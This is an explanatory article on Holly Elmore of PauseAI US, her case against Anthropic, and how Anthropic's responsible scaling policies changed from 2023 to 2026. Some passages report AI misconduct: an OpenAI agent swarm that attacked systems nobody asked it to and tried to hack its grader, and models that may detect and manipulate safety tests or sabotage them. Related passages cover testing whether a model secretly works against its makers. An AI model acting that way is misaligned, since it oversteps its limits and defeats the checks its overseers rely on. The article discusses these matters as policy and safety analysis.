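# Holly Elmore's criticism of Anthropic and of responsible scaling policies

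## Who is Holly Elmore, and what is a responsible scaling policy?

Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence. She is a persistent critic of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which Anthropic was the first to publish. In an RSP, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose models) sets out which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more dangerous. Companies write their own RSPs, and no law required one when the first appeared in 2023.

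Elmore and many of the people she criticises agree that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Many of them also share a background in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. They disagree about what someone who believes in the extinction risk should do, particularly whether such a person can work at Anthropic.

### From evolutionary biology to protest

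Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she organised for effective altruism (EA) from 2014 to 2020. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, an EA research group, according to a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024). She knew about AI from friends and reading, and said on The Inside View podcast (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*) that she began her own work on it in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

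She changed her mind because the polls that followed showed wide public support for regulating AI and even for pausing it. People in AI safety had always told her that the subject was too strange for voters and politicians, so they had to find a technical fix themselves. She thought the polls had made that advice obsolete. She expected others to see the same opportunity, but few were interested, so she started organising on her own.

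Her first protest, in 2023, brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to download. The second, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven protests around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Meta protest got far more press. Elmore told The Inside View that she was not sure why, but suspected that people follow a complaint more easily when it is aimed at a company. She planned her next protest at OpenAI partly for that reason.

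She set up PauseAI US to carry on this work. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a profile from December 2025, dates the founding to "2023/2024". In late 2024 the organization listed a team of three, budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, and had money only until the end of that year. One of the three, Felix De Simone, had by then spoken to 16 congressional offices and reported that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI.

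In 2026 Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington because she wanted to talk to elected representatives herself. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had once expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting directly against the industry. The group now mainly works to get constituents to talk to their representatives.

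The move fits her doubt that AI alignment research, which tries to build systems that will not come into conflict with people, can work without government. A system that can do great good can also do great harm, and she thinks only how people govern it determines which it does. She also objects that the research now happens either inside AI companies or with their permission, which outsiders need to examine the models. When Shapira asked for her probability of disaster, she said 50 to 60 percent, but added that she does not really think in those terms and finds the present risk intolerable whatever the exact figure.

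### What PauseAI US asks for

Elmore uses "pause" to mean an indefinite, worldwide halt to training models that take significantly more resources than existing ones. She wants a treaty comparable to the one on nuclear non-proliferation to establish the pause, and wants it to last until it is safe to continue. In *Pause World*, she imagines oversight by a body like the United Nations, but she would consider even a treaty between the United States and China an improvement.

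Elmore rejects a "surgical" pause, timed for the moment when models are about to become dangerous. She compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge, when nobody knows where the edge is. She argued on The Inside View that anyone who could tell when models were about to become dangerous would already have solved much of the safety problem.

PauseAI US told donors that it could do good even if it never gets the treaty it wants. It said most of its effect would probably come from widening the range of policies that politicians take seriously, which makes milder measures easier to pass. It also supports federal and state safeguards on AI development.

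People often confuse three other names with PauseAI US. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, often called PauseAI Global, in Utrecht in May 2023. It coordinates national groups in several countries, and its *Theory of Change* contains nearly the same demand as Elmore's: a global halt until people know how to develop frontier AI safely and under democratic control. PauseAI US is nonetheless separate. da Rui and Fournes, writing for PauseAI, call it "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

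Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, including breaking the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The two men started a breakaway group, Stop AI, in 2024. Stop AI says it removed them both in 2025.

People from several groups have rallied in San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race." Elmore spoke at one of these protests in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and members of Stop AI also took part. About two dozen people attended a later rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference on September 17, the conference's last day, Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

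The confusion has caused problems for Elmore. After an attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026, reporters found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Elmore told Goldman that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that the group was "being really smeared with a connection to this event".

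### Anthropic

Former OpenAI researchers and managers, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. They presented it as a company that would put safety first, and they argue that they need to build frontier models to do safety research on them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which the founders designed to eventually choose a majority of the board. Like these arrangements, the RSP is meant to give people a reason to trust Anthropic, by stating publicly what the company would refuse to do.

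### How a responsible scaling policy works

The general idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from September 2023, defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability includes letting outsiders check that the company is keeping its commitments, and ensuring that it doesn't change the policy hastily or secretly.

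The core of a responsible scaling policy is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the company will not go on without safeguard Y. A company can make this promise without agreeing with Elmore that the danger is already here, as long as it agrees on what the danger would look like. METR hoped that this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

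With advice from METR, Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy a week before METR's explanation. It deals only with catastrophes (for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. For these risks, Anthropic set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

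| Level | What the model can do | Needed to train and store it | Needed to use or release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic; a chess program, for example | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as bioweapons information too unreliable to be of use | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, ways to report problems |
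| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level ability to act on its own | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat, and that states can beat only at significant expense | Expert attackers fail to get catastrophic help from it; automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined in 2023 | To be settled before training an ASL-3 model | To be settled later |

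Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It measured the added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and explicitly excluded other companies' models from the comparison. A competitor's release of something catastrophic would not justify Anthropic doing the same.

Staff were to test for signs of the next level's capabilities every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods, so it rises with both bigger training runs and better methods. The tests were to measure what the model knows, even if it refuses to help, because a thief could remove the refusals for less than one percent of the cost of training.

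A model could become dangerous between one round of tests and the next. Anthropic therefore planned to design its tests to give a warning early, when effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before the model reached the level of real concern. Because the tests would be repeated after each fourfold increase, a model that narrowly passed one round should fail the next before it became dangerous. This works only if the sixfold estimate is right, and Anthropic admitted that testing for dangerous capabilities was a young science and that its tests would not be comprehensive.

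When a test shows that a model has reached the threshold for the next level, the company checks whether that level's safeguards are ready. Training continues under them if they are and stops if they aren't. Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to keep them safe, and that it would manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

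METR suggested that even then a developer might continue in some scenarios if it thought rivals were creating unacceptable risks, had exhausted other remedies, and openly declared that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's narrower exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and required the company to consult governments.

### An invented example

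Suppose Anthropic is training a new model under the 2023 policy, and its last tested model used 1 unit of effective compute. At 4 units, staff test whether the new model can help with bioweapons and find nothing alarming. At 16 units, they test again by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group a search engine. The group with the model does much better at planning an attack, which is the warning sign the test was meant to detect.

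In the worst case, the model became able to trigger the test just after the first round, at slightly more than 4 units. Real danger would then begin at slightly more than 24 units. Training is now at 16, so only slightly more than 8 units would remain.

Anthropic's misuse filters are working, but its security is behind schedule, and a competent criminal gang could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the policy, the staff stop training and investigate. If they decide that the test was too sensitive, they design a better one, the board approves a revised policy after consulting the Trust, and training resumes. If they decide that the model is close to ASL-3, training stays stopped until the security is finished, perhaps seven months later, while customers keep using the older models. If the model has already reached ASL-3, the staff lock down the weights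 immediately, and senior managers, including the chief executive, consider whether to delete them.

Finishing the security measures would only allow training to resume. Before anyone inside or outside the company could use the model, expert testers would have to try and fail to get serious help with a weapon from it with the filters on.

Anthropic makes every decision in this story. Its staff design the test and judge whether a bad result means a dangerous model or a faulty test, knowing that finding the model dangerous would set the company back seven months while its rivals keep training. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the board and the Trust each quarter, but no outside body can order the pause or forbid a change to the rules. This is self-governance, in which the company writes, interprets and enforces its own rules, and can change them. Anthropic has since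 changed them several times, and in version 3.0, of February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Elmore claims that Anthropic is an ordinary frontier AI company and that it speeds up the race it says it wants to make safe. She also claims that responsible scaling policies take the place of the regulation that is needed. Either claim could be true without the other. Anthropic might be speeding up the race even if legislators can use its policy as a first draft of regulation. Or legislators might put off regulating because of Anthropic's promises, even if the company is slowing the race.

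## Does Anthropic slow the AI race or speed it up?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes part of Elmore's first claim. "Being ahead also accelerates the field," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026. He maintains that the company's record still supports its strategy of leaving the world at less risk from AI than if Anthropic did not exist. Elmore thinks he has chosen a comparison that flatters Anthropic.

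### Anthropic's case

Part of the case is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Amodei made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), while explaining why he saw little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause. He wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, a company that stayed far behind the frontier would learn little about alignment from the models it studied.

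Anthropic also hopes to get its rivals to adopt responsible practices, a strategy Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for a company that is behind.

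Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the EA funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, made a similar point to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, saying that some ways of reducing AI risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. Wiblin noted that Karnofsky has a big financial stake in Anthropic's success because his wife is a cofounder and president of the company.

Finally, Anthropic's leaders believe that others would build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that holding back would either deprive people of AI's benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he thinks how each of them builds it matters enormously.

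### "The Anthropic defense"

This argument defends what Anthropic does by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Elmore calls it "the Anthropic defense" and objects that the company chooses the comparison that excuses it. Anthropic compares the real world with one where it does not exist and its rivals carry on much as they are. It could also compare the real world with one where its founders had instead spent those years asking governments to stop everyone.

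In a June 2026 conversation with Shapira, Elmore summed up Anthropic's position as "everybody else should be stopped first and then we'll stop". A company can hold that position for as long as it has a rival. Elmore compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, and asked why anyone who saw the danger would not stop the train first and decide later whether to restart it. She also doubted that competition explains everything Anthropic does, since the company could stay the best developer of frontier models without releasing them so often.

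Her other objection is that Anthropic does not stop even when its excuse, that someone less careful would do it otherwise, gets weaker. That excuse is a better defence for a company in third place than for the leader, whose rivals are partly racing to catch up with it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as "currently winning that AI race" by September 2026. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not win the race. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

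### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that without Anthropic the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 percent. Suppose also that Anthropic's safety work, including the practices that other companies copy, lowers the chance by 2 percentage points, while its competition makes everyone hurry and raises the chance by x points. The risk with Anthropic is then 20 − 2 + x percent, so Anthropic has helped if x is below 2 and done harm if x is above 2.

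To work out x, someone would have to know how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of Anthropic, and how much risk each lost year of preparation adds. Suppose Anthropic brings it forward by six months:

| Risk added by each lost year (invented) | x | Risk with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 19% |
| 4 points | 2 | 20% |
| 8 points | 4 | 22% |

Nobody has measured x, and the 2 points of benefit are also a guess. Companies keep their plans secret, and nobody can observe what would have happened since 2021 without Anthropic.

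Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. This is awkward for him, because it implies that losing six months could be very harmful. He could reply that a year lost in 2023, when there was little to study, matters less than a year gained now. But this reply works only if the early hurry did not also shorten the period he now wants to lengthen.

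The verdict can depend on the comparison even if x is known. Suppose the founders would have reduced the risk to 17 percent by campaigning for a pause instead. If x is 1, the risk with Anthropic is 19 percent, which is lower than the 20 percent risk without the company but higher than the 17 percent risk if its founders had campaigned.

Some critics would object to Anthropic even if its benefits outweighed its harms. They think it is wrong to build something likely to kill people, whether or not somebody else would build it. Anthropic's defenders reply that these critics ignore what a frontier company can do, such as pushing for regulation and showing that better practices are possible.

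### Claude 3 and the promise not to push the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. This surprised people in AI safety who had understood, from talking to the company's leaders in its early years, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but would not release anything that pushed the frontier forward. The company had not published such a promise, though it had written in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

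Defenders of the Claude 3 release pointed out that GPT-4 was already a year old. They said that claiming to beat it slightly on selected tests was ordinary advertising and would hardly speed up the race. They also argued that a company that wanted others to adopt its safety practices needed influence in the industry, and therefore good products. Critics answered that early users found Claude 3 noticeably better than GPT-4. They added that rivals react when they appear to be falling behind, so even an exaggerated advertisement could make them hurry.

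The episode is weak evidence about whether Anthropic slows the race or speeds it up, because OpenAI had every reason to train a successor to GPT-4 whatever Anthropic did. It is better evidence about how far outsiders can rely on Anthropic's restraint. Some people had trusted the company partly because of an understanding that they could not point to in writing, and it competed for first place once it was able to.

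### The halt on Fable 5

In June 2026 a US export-control directive halted access to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Trump administration lifted the controls on June 30, after the Commerce Department had reviewed its national security concerns and Anthropic had worked with the government, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return on July 1, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

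Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department never gave reasons for the controls, which came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Elmore was delighted with the halt, which was under way when she did her interview with Shapira. She thought export controls were a "bizarro" way to go about it, but believed the government's real aim was to undo the release. She supported the halt mainly because she thought that if the technology is as dangerous as Anthropic says, the company should not release it. She said Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release, then decided that safeguards on access would be enough, although people had found ways around the safeguards of every major model. She thought Anthropic should have used the model only to strengthen computer defences, in some kind of partnership with the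 government.

She also had a political reason. Many people had believed nothing could stop a new technology, and now they had seen the White House stop one. Elmore had interpreted an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as the company trying to keep control of Claude even when the military was using it. She thinks that control belongs to elected officials, and was upset when people in AI safety said the government was treating Anthropic unfairly.

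Shapira supports PauseAI US, but he objected that Fable itself was not the problem. He expected it to help people defending computers more than people attacking them, especially since Anthropic had given the defenders a head start. He distinguished it from a future superintelligence, which he thinks is likely to escape control. He would happily freeze AI where it was, but he did not want to give up what it could already do, because the tools of early 2026 had made a huge difference to his life compared with those of 2022. He said Anthropic's gamble had been reckless but seemed to have paid off, and he saw no reason to throw away the gains.

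Elmore replied that a few days without a disaster did not show that the gamble had paid off, because someone might still get around the safeguards and use the model for a biological attack. She also worried about its psychological effects, and described an AI safety researcher who could not sleep because he was working with Fable and took out his laptop on dates. She compared the reasoning to surviving many rounds of Russian roulette and concluding that the game is safe. She said that people will never learn to stop if they always wait until the danger is great enough, and that "the way that we learn to turn around is by turning around now."

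Shapira conceded that Fable might be more dangerous than he had thought, and agreed that people should get used to going without a model that seems safe. He still held to his point about the value of existing AI. The two were partly arguing about different things, since he was asking whether this model did more good than harm and she was asking what habit the government and the industry should form.

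The halt shows that a government can stop a frontier company quickly, which weakens the claim that development is unstoppable. It is much weaker evidence on whether stopping Anthropic slows the race, because it was in effect a unilateral pause imposed from outside. Elmore saw this problem, and said the complaint she wanted to hear was that OpenAI's Codex should get the same treatment. The government did not explain its decision, so the halt cannot count as an official finding that Fable was too dangerous.

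### Anthropic asks for a slowdown

During the argument over Claude 3, one critic suggested that Anthropic could stay in the race while asking governments to impose a worldwide pause and seeking an agreement with its rivals to slow down. A more sympathetic commenter replied that loud public support for a pause would not attract investors. In 2026 Anthropic did some of what the critic had suggested, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

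According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, published on June 4, warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, could arrive within two years. The Fudan article describes the document as a call for the major companies to slow down or temporarily pause. It also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

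Anthropic's wording was more cautious than that. In the passage quoted in Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. It thought slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that without global coordination companies would have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down in that passage.

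Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they had done so, not "halting model training or technical progress".

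His November essay added principles for a law and some steps that Anthropic was taking by itself.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Did it bind Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| June | An option for the world to slow or temporarily pause frontier development | No |
| September | Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Yes, by its own promise |
| September | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | No; needs other companies and some government support |
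| September | Coordination with authoritarian governments | No; needs governments |
| November | A law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier | Only if legislators pass it |
| November | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities | Yes, as a voluntary experiment |
| November | A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | Anthropic had already decided on it |

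The evaluator promise is the best evidence here for the Race to the Top. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched it within about a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026). By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Evaluators let outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down themselves.

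Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay. It was a real sacrifice: Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits what the delay can achieve, because a rival a month behind can take the lead and advance the frontier before the six weeks are over.

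The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, citing Reuters. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short it was. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

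The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Elmore considers far too friendly to Anthropic, came close to her view of the company's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also run its Race to the Top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks the second race does not justify the first if the safety practices at "the top" are still woefully inadequate, as he believes they are. He strongly supports Amodei's position that a federal law should leave states free to go further.

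It is unclear whether Elmore has replied to the June statement or the September essay. Her interview with Shapira came before the essay, so it was not a response to Amodei's plan. But the plan falls well short of what she has asked for since 2023. Elmore wants a treaty to stop or pause AI development, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November.

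## Are responsible scaling policies a step towards regulation or a substitute for it?

In 2023 several people who wanted to slow AI development argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were the practical way to do it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, went furthest and called RSPs "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP.

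### From promise to law

Hubinger described one way in which things could go well, without predicting that they would:

1. Frontier AI companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they have met set targets for safety and security.
2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding rules on every company.
3. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to test whether one is secretly working against its makers.
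4. Governments make those tests compulsory, and a company whose model might be able to seize power must pass them or stop scaling.

The third step was the hard one because nobody had a reliable test of whether a model that could seize power would try to. Hubinger thought companies could already test what a model was able to do, by training it to try its best at a dangerous task. He wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies for the missing test, so that scaling would stop at that point if nobody developed one.

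He expected companies to accept this because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and people give up possible profits more readily than present ones. He also thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry had agreed to a standard. He welcomed campaigns for a pause as a way to build public support, but found their demands too vague to act on.

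Holden Karnofsky's defence was more guarded. He disclosed that his marriage gave him a financial interest in OpenAI as well as Anthropic. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause. For example, a government might ban large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, which would make the race faster when the ban ended. Like METR, he hoped RSPs would also attract people who considered the danger remote. He admitted that governments might treat the policies as sufficient. He said regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

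Paul Christiano had a different kind of interest, since METR credits him with much of the thinking behind RSPs. He estimated that a very good policy could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk. He supported RSPs because he expected them to make regulation easier, and said he would have had significant reservations otherwise. He praised Anthropic for promising to define its ASL-4 tests before scaling past ASL-3. But he noted that the company's board could approve changes to the policy, and he wanted effective independent oversight.

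METR itself expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It reworded this passage a month after publication because readers worried that it would seem to offer RSPs in place of regulation or an immediate global pause.

### "The guilty parties"

Elmore objects to letting AI companies decide what safety commitments to make. In an undated forum exchange about whether effective altruists would have campaigned against slavery, someone gave her an example of people freeing slaves. Elmore answered that this was not abolition and was more like voluntary safety commitments. She thought neither cause should be left to "the whims of the guilty parties". A slaveholder who frees some slaves does real good, but slavery continues and the next slaveholder can refuse.

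She also thinks testing can do harm when no one acts on the results. She told Shapira in 2026 that if information about models is "not connected to any decisions, then it can almost be worse", because it gives people the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. She was talking mainly about commentators who study each new model and then keep using it. The objection does not fit the 2023 RSP well, because if-then commitments are meant to connect tests to decisions.

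Her third objection is that Anthropic can rewrite its promises. She said Hubinger had argued to her that conditional commitments were the way forward, and that Anthropic had since dropped them twice, each time explaining that it now knew better. She sees no reason for outsiders to rely on the company's commitments if it follows them only while it agrees with them.

By the time of that interview, she knew how the policy had fared, but other critics had made similar objections in 2023. One, replying to Hubinger, pointed out that a company deciding when to end its own pause faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale. He wanted companies to prove to an outside body that scaling was safe before they continued. Another critic complained that Anthropic's approach assumed people could manage the risks of further scaling at all.

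A group campaigning for a halt complained that its work had become harder because many people in AI safety endorsed RSPs much more loudly than they expressed their private belief that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. This is direct testimony that RSPs weakened the case for stronger measures, although the group was competing with RSPs for attention.

### The safeguards of May 2025

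Anthropic kept the first promise that came due. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. It ran classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, and paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make model weights harder to steal.

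Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the RSP, later wrote that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The classifiers had to work in every product and on partners' platforms, and they annoyed customers whose harmless requests they blocked. Staff with other priorities cooperated because the company had made a public commitment. This is an insider's account, but it describes a test that led to a decision that burdened the company, which is what Elmore says is missing.

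It did not show whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause if that meant delaying its next model, because the safeguards were ready when the company needed them.

### Did Anthropic drop its commitments twice?

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since 2023. Two were major, which matches Elmore's count, but they affected the central promise differently.

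| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six, dropped the sixfold safety margin, and stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests by the time it built models at the current level |
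| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and dropped the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Noted that Anthropic may still choose to pause; let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
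| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research; limited the right to see completely unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Although weaker in some respects, Version 2.0 required Anthropic to argue that a model was far from a dangerous threshold, whereas before the company only had to run tests chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

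Anthropic dropped the commitment that mattered most to Elmore once, in February 2026, but it dropped smaller promises in at least three versions of the policy. Version 2.1 is particularly awkward for the policy's defenders because, two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it removed the promise about ASL-4 tests that Christiano had praised. The company said dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

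### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies kept going, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

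It also added two kinds of document. A Risk Report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including models that only its staff can use, and explains why the company went ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company will publicly grade itself. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set this goal, wrote the test and judged the result itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

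Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic uses that situation to justify the new policy.

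Anthropic can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic promised something similar in its 2023 policy, but it can now decline to pause next time without breaking a promise.

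### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' replies

Karnofsky led the rewrite and takes significant responsibility for it. He says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but concedes that the company gave people the impression of a binding promise to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, like Odysseus. Habryka still thinks the company was right to abandon a policy it could not follow, and that people should hold it accountable for making the promise.

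Karnofsky argues that the promise to pause was corrupting the tests. The next thresholds required security against states, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without stopping development, potentially for years. Everyone knew that declaring a model past a threshold could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not yet that capable, although he does not think staff made unreasonable judgments. He expects them to find it easier to be honest about the risk when their answer cannot trigger a pause.

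This is a serious objection to RSPs, and it comes from someone who helped invent them. Hubinger's plan needed a test with severe consequences, but those consequences give a company a reason to find nothing when it runs the test itself. Karnofsky dealt with this problem by removing the consequences. Another solution would be an outside tester with the power to enforce the result, which is closer to what Elmore wants.

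Karnofsky does not believe such a policy will lead any frontier AI company to slow down significantly on its own. He imagines regulators reading version 3.0 and concluding, "We can't leave this up to the companies," and says they would be right.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but then warmed to it. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to retain a promise it would not keep, and they value the new reports. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They also say that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

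Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, concluding that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on in making important decisions, though he thanked it for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. In a separate piece, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he found that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. He thinks outsiders must now decide whether they trust Anthropic's leaders to choose well, since they can no longer tell from the policy what those leaders will do.

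### The tests have not matured

Hubinger's third step has gone badly so far. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. In version 3.4 it wrote that it could not specify in great detail in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It also declined to guarantee that it could keep ruling out sabotage by its own models, because they may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

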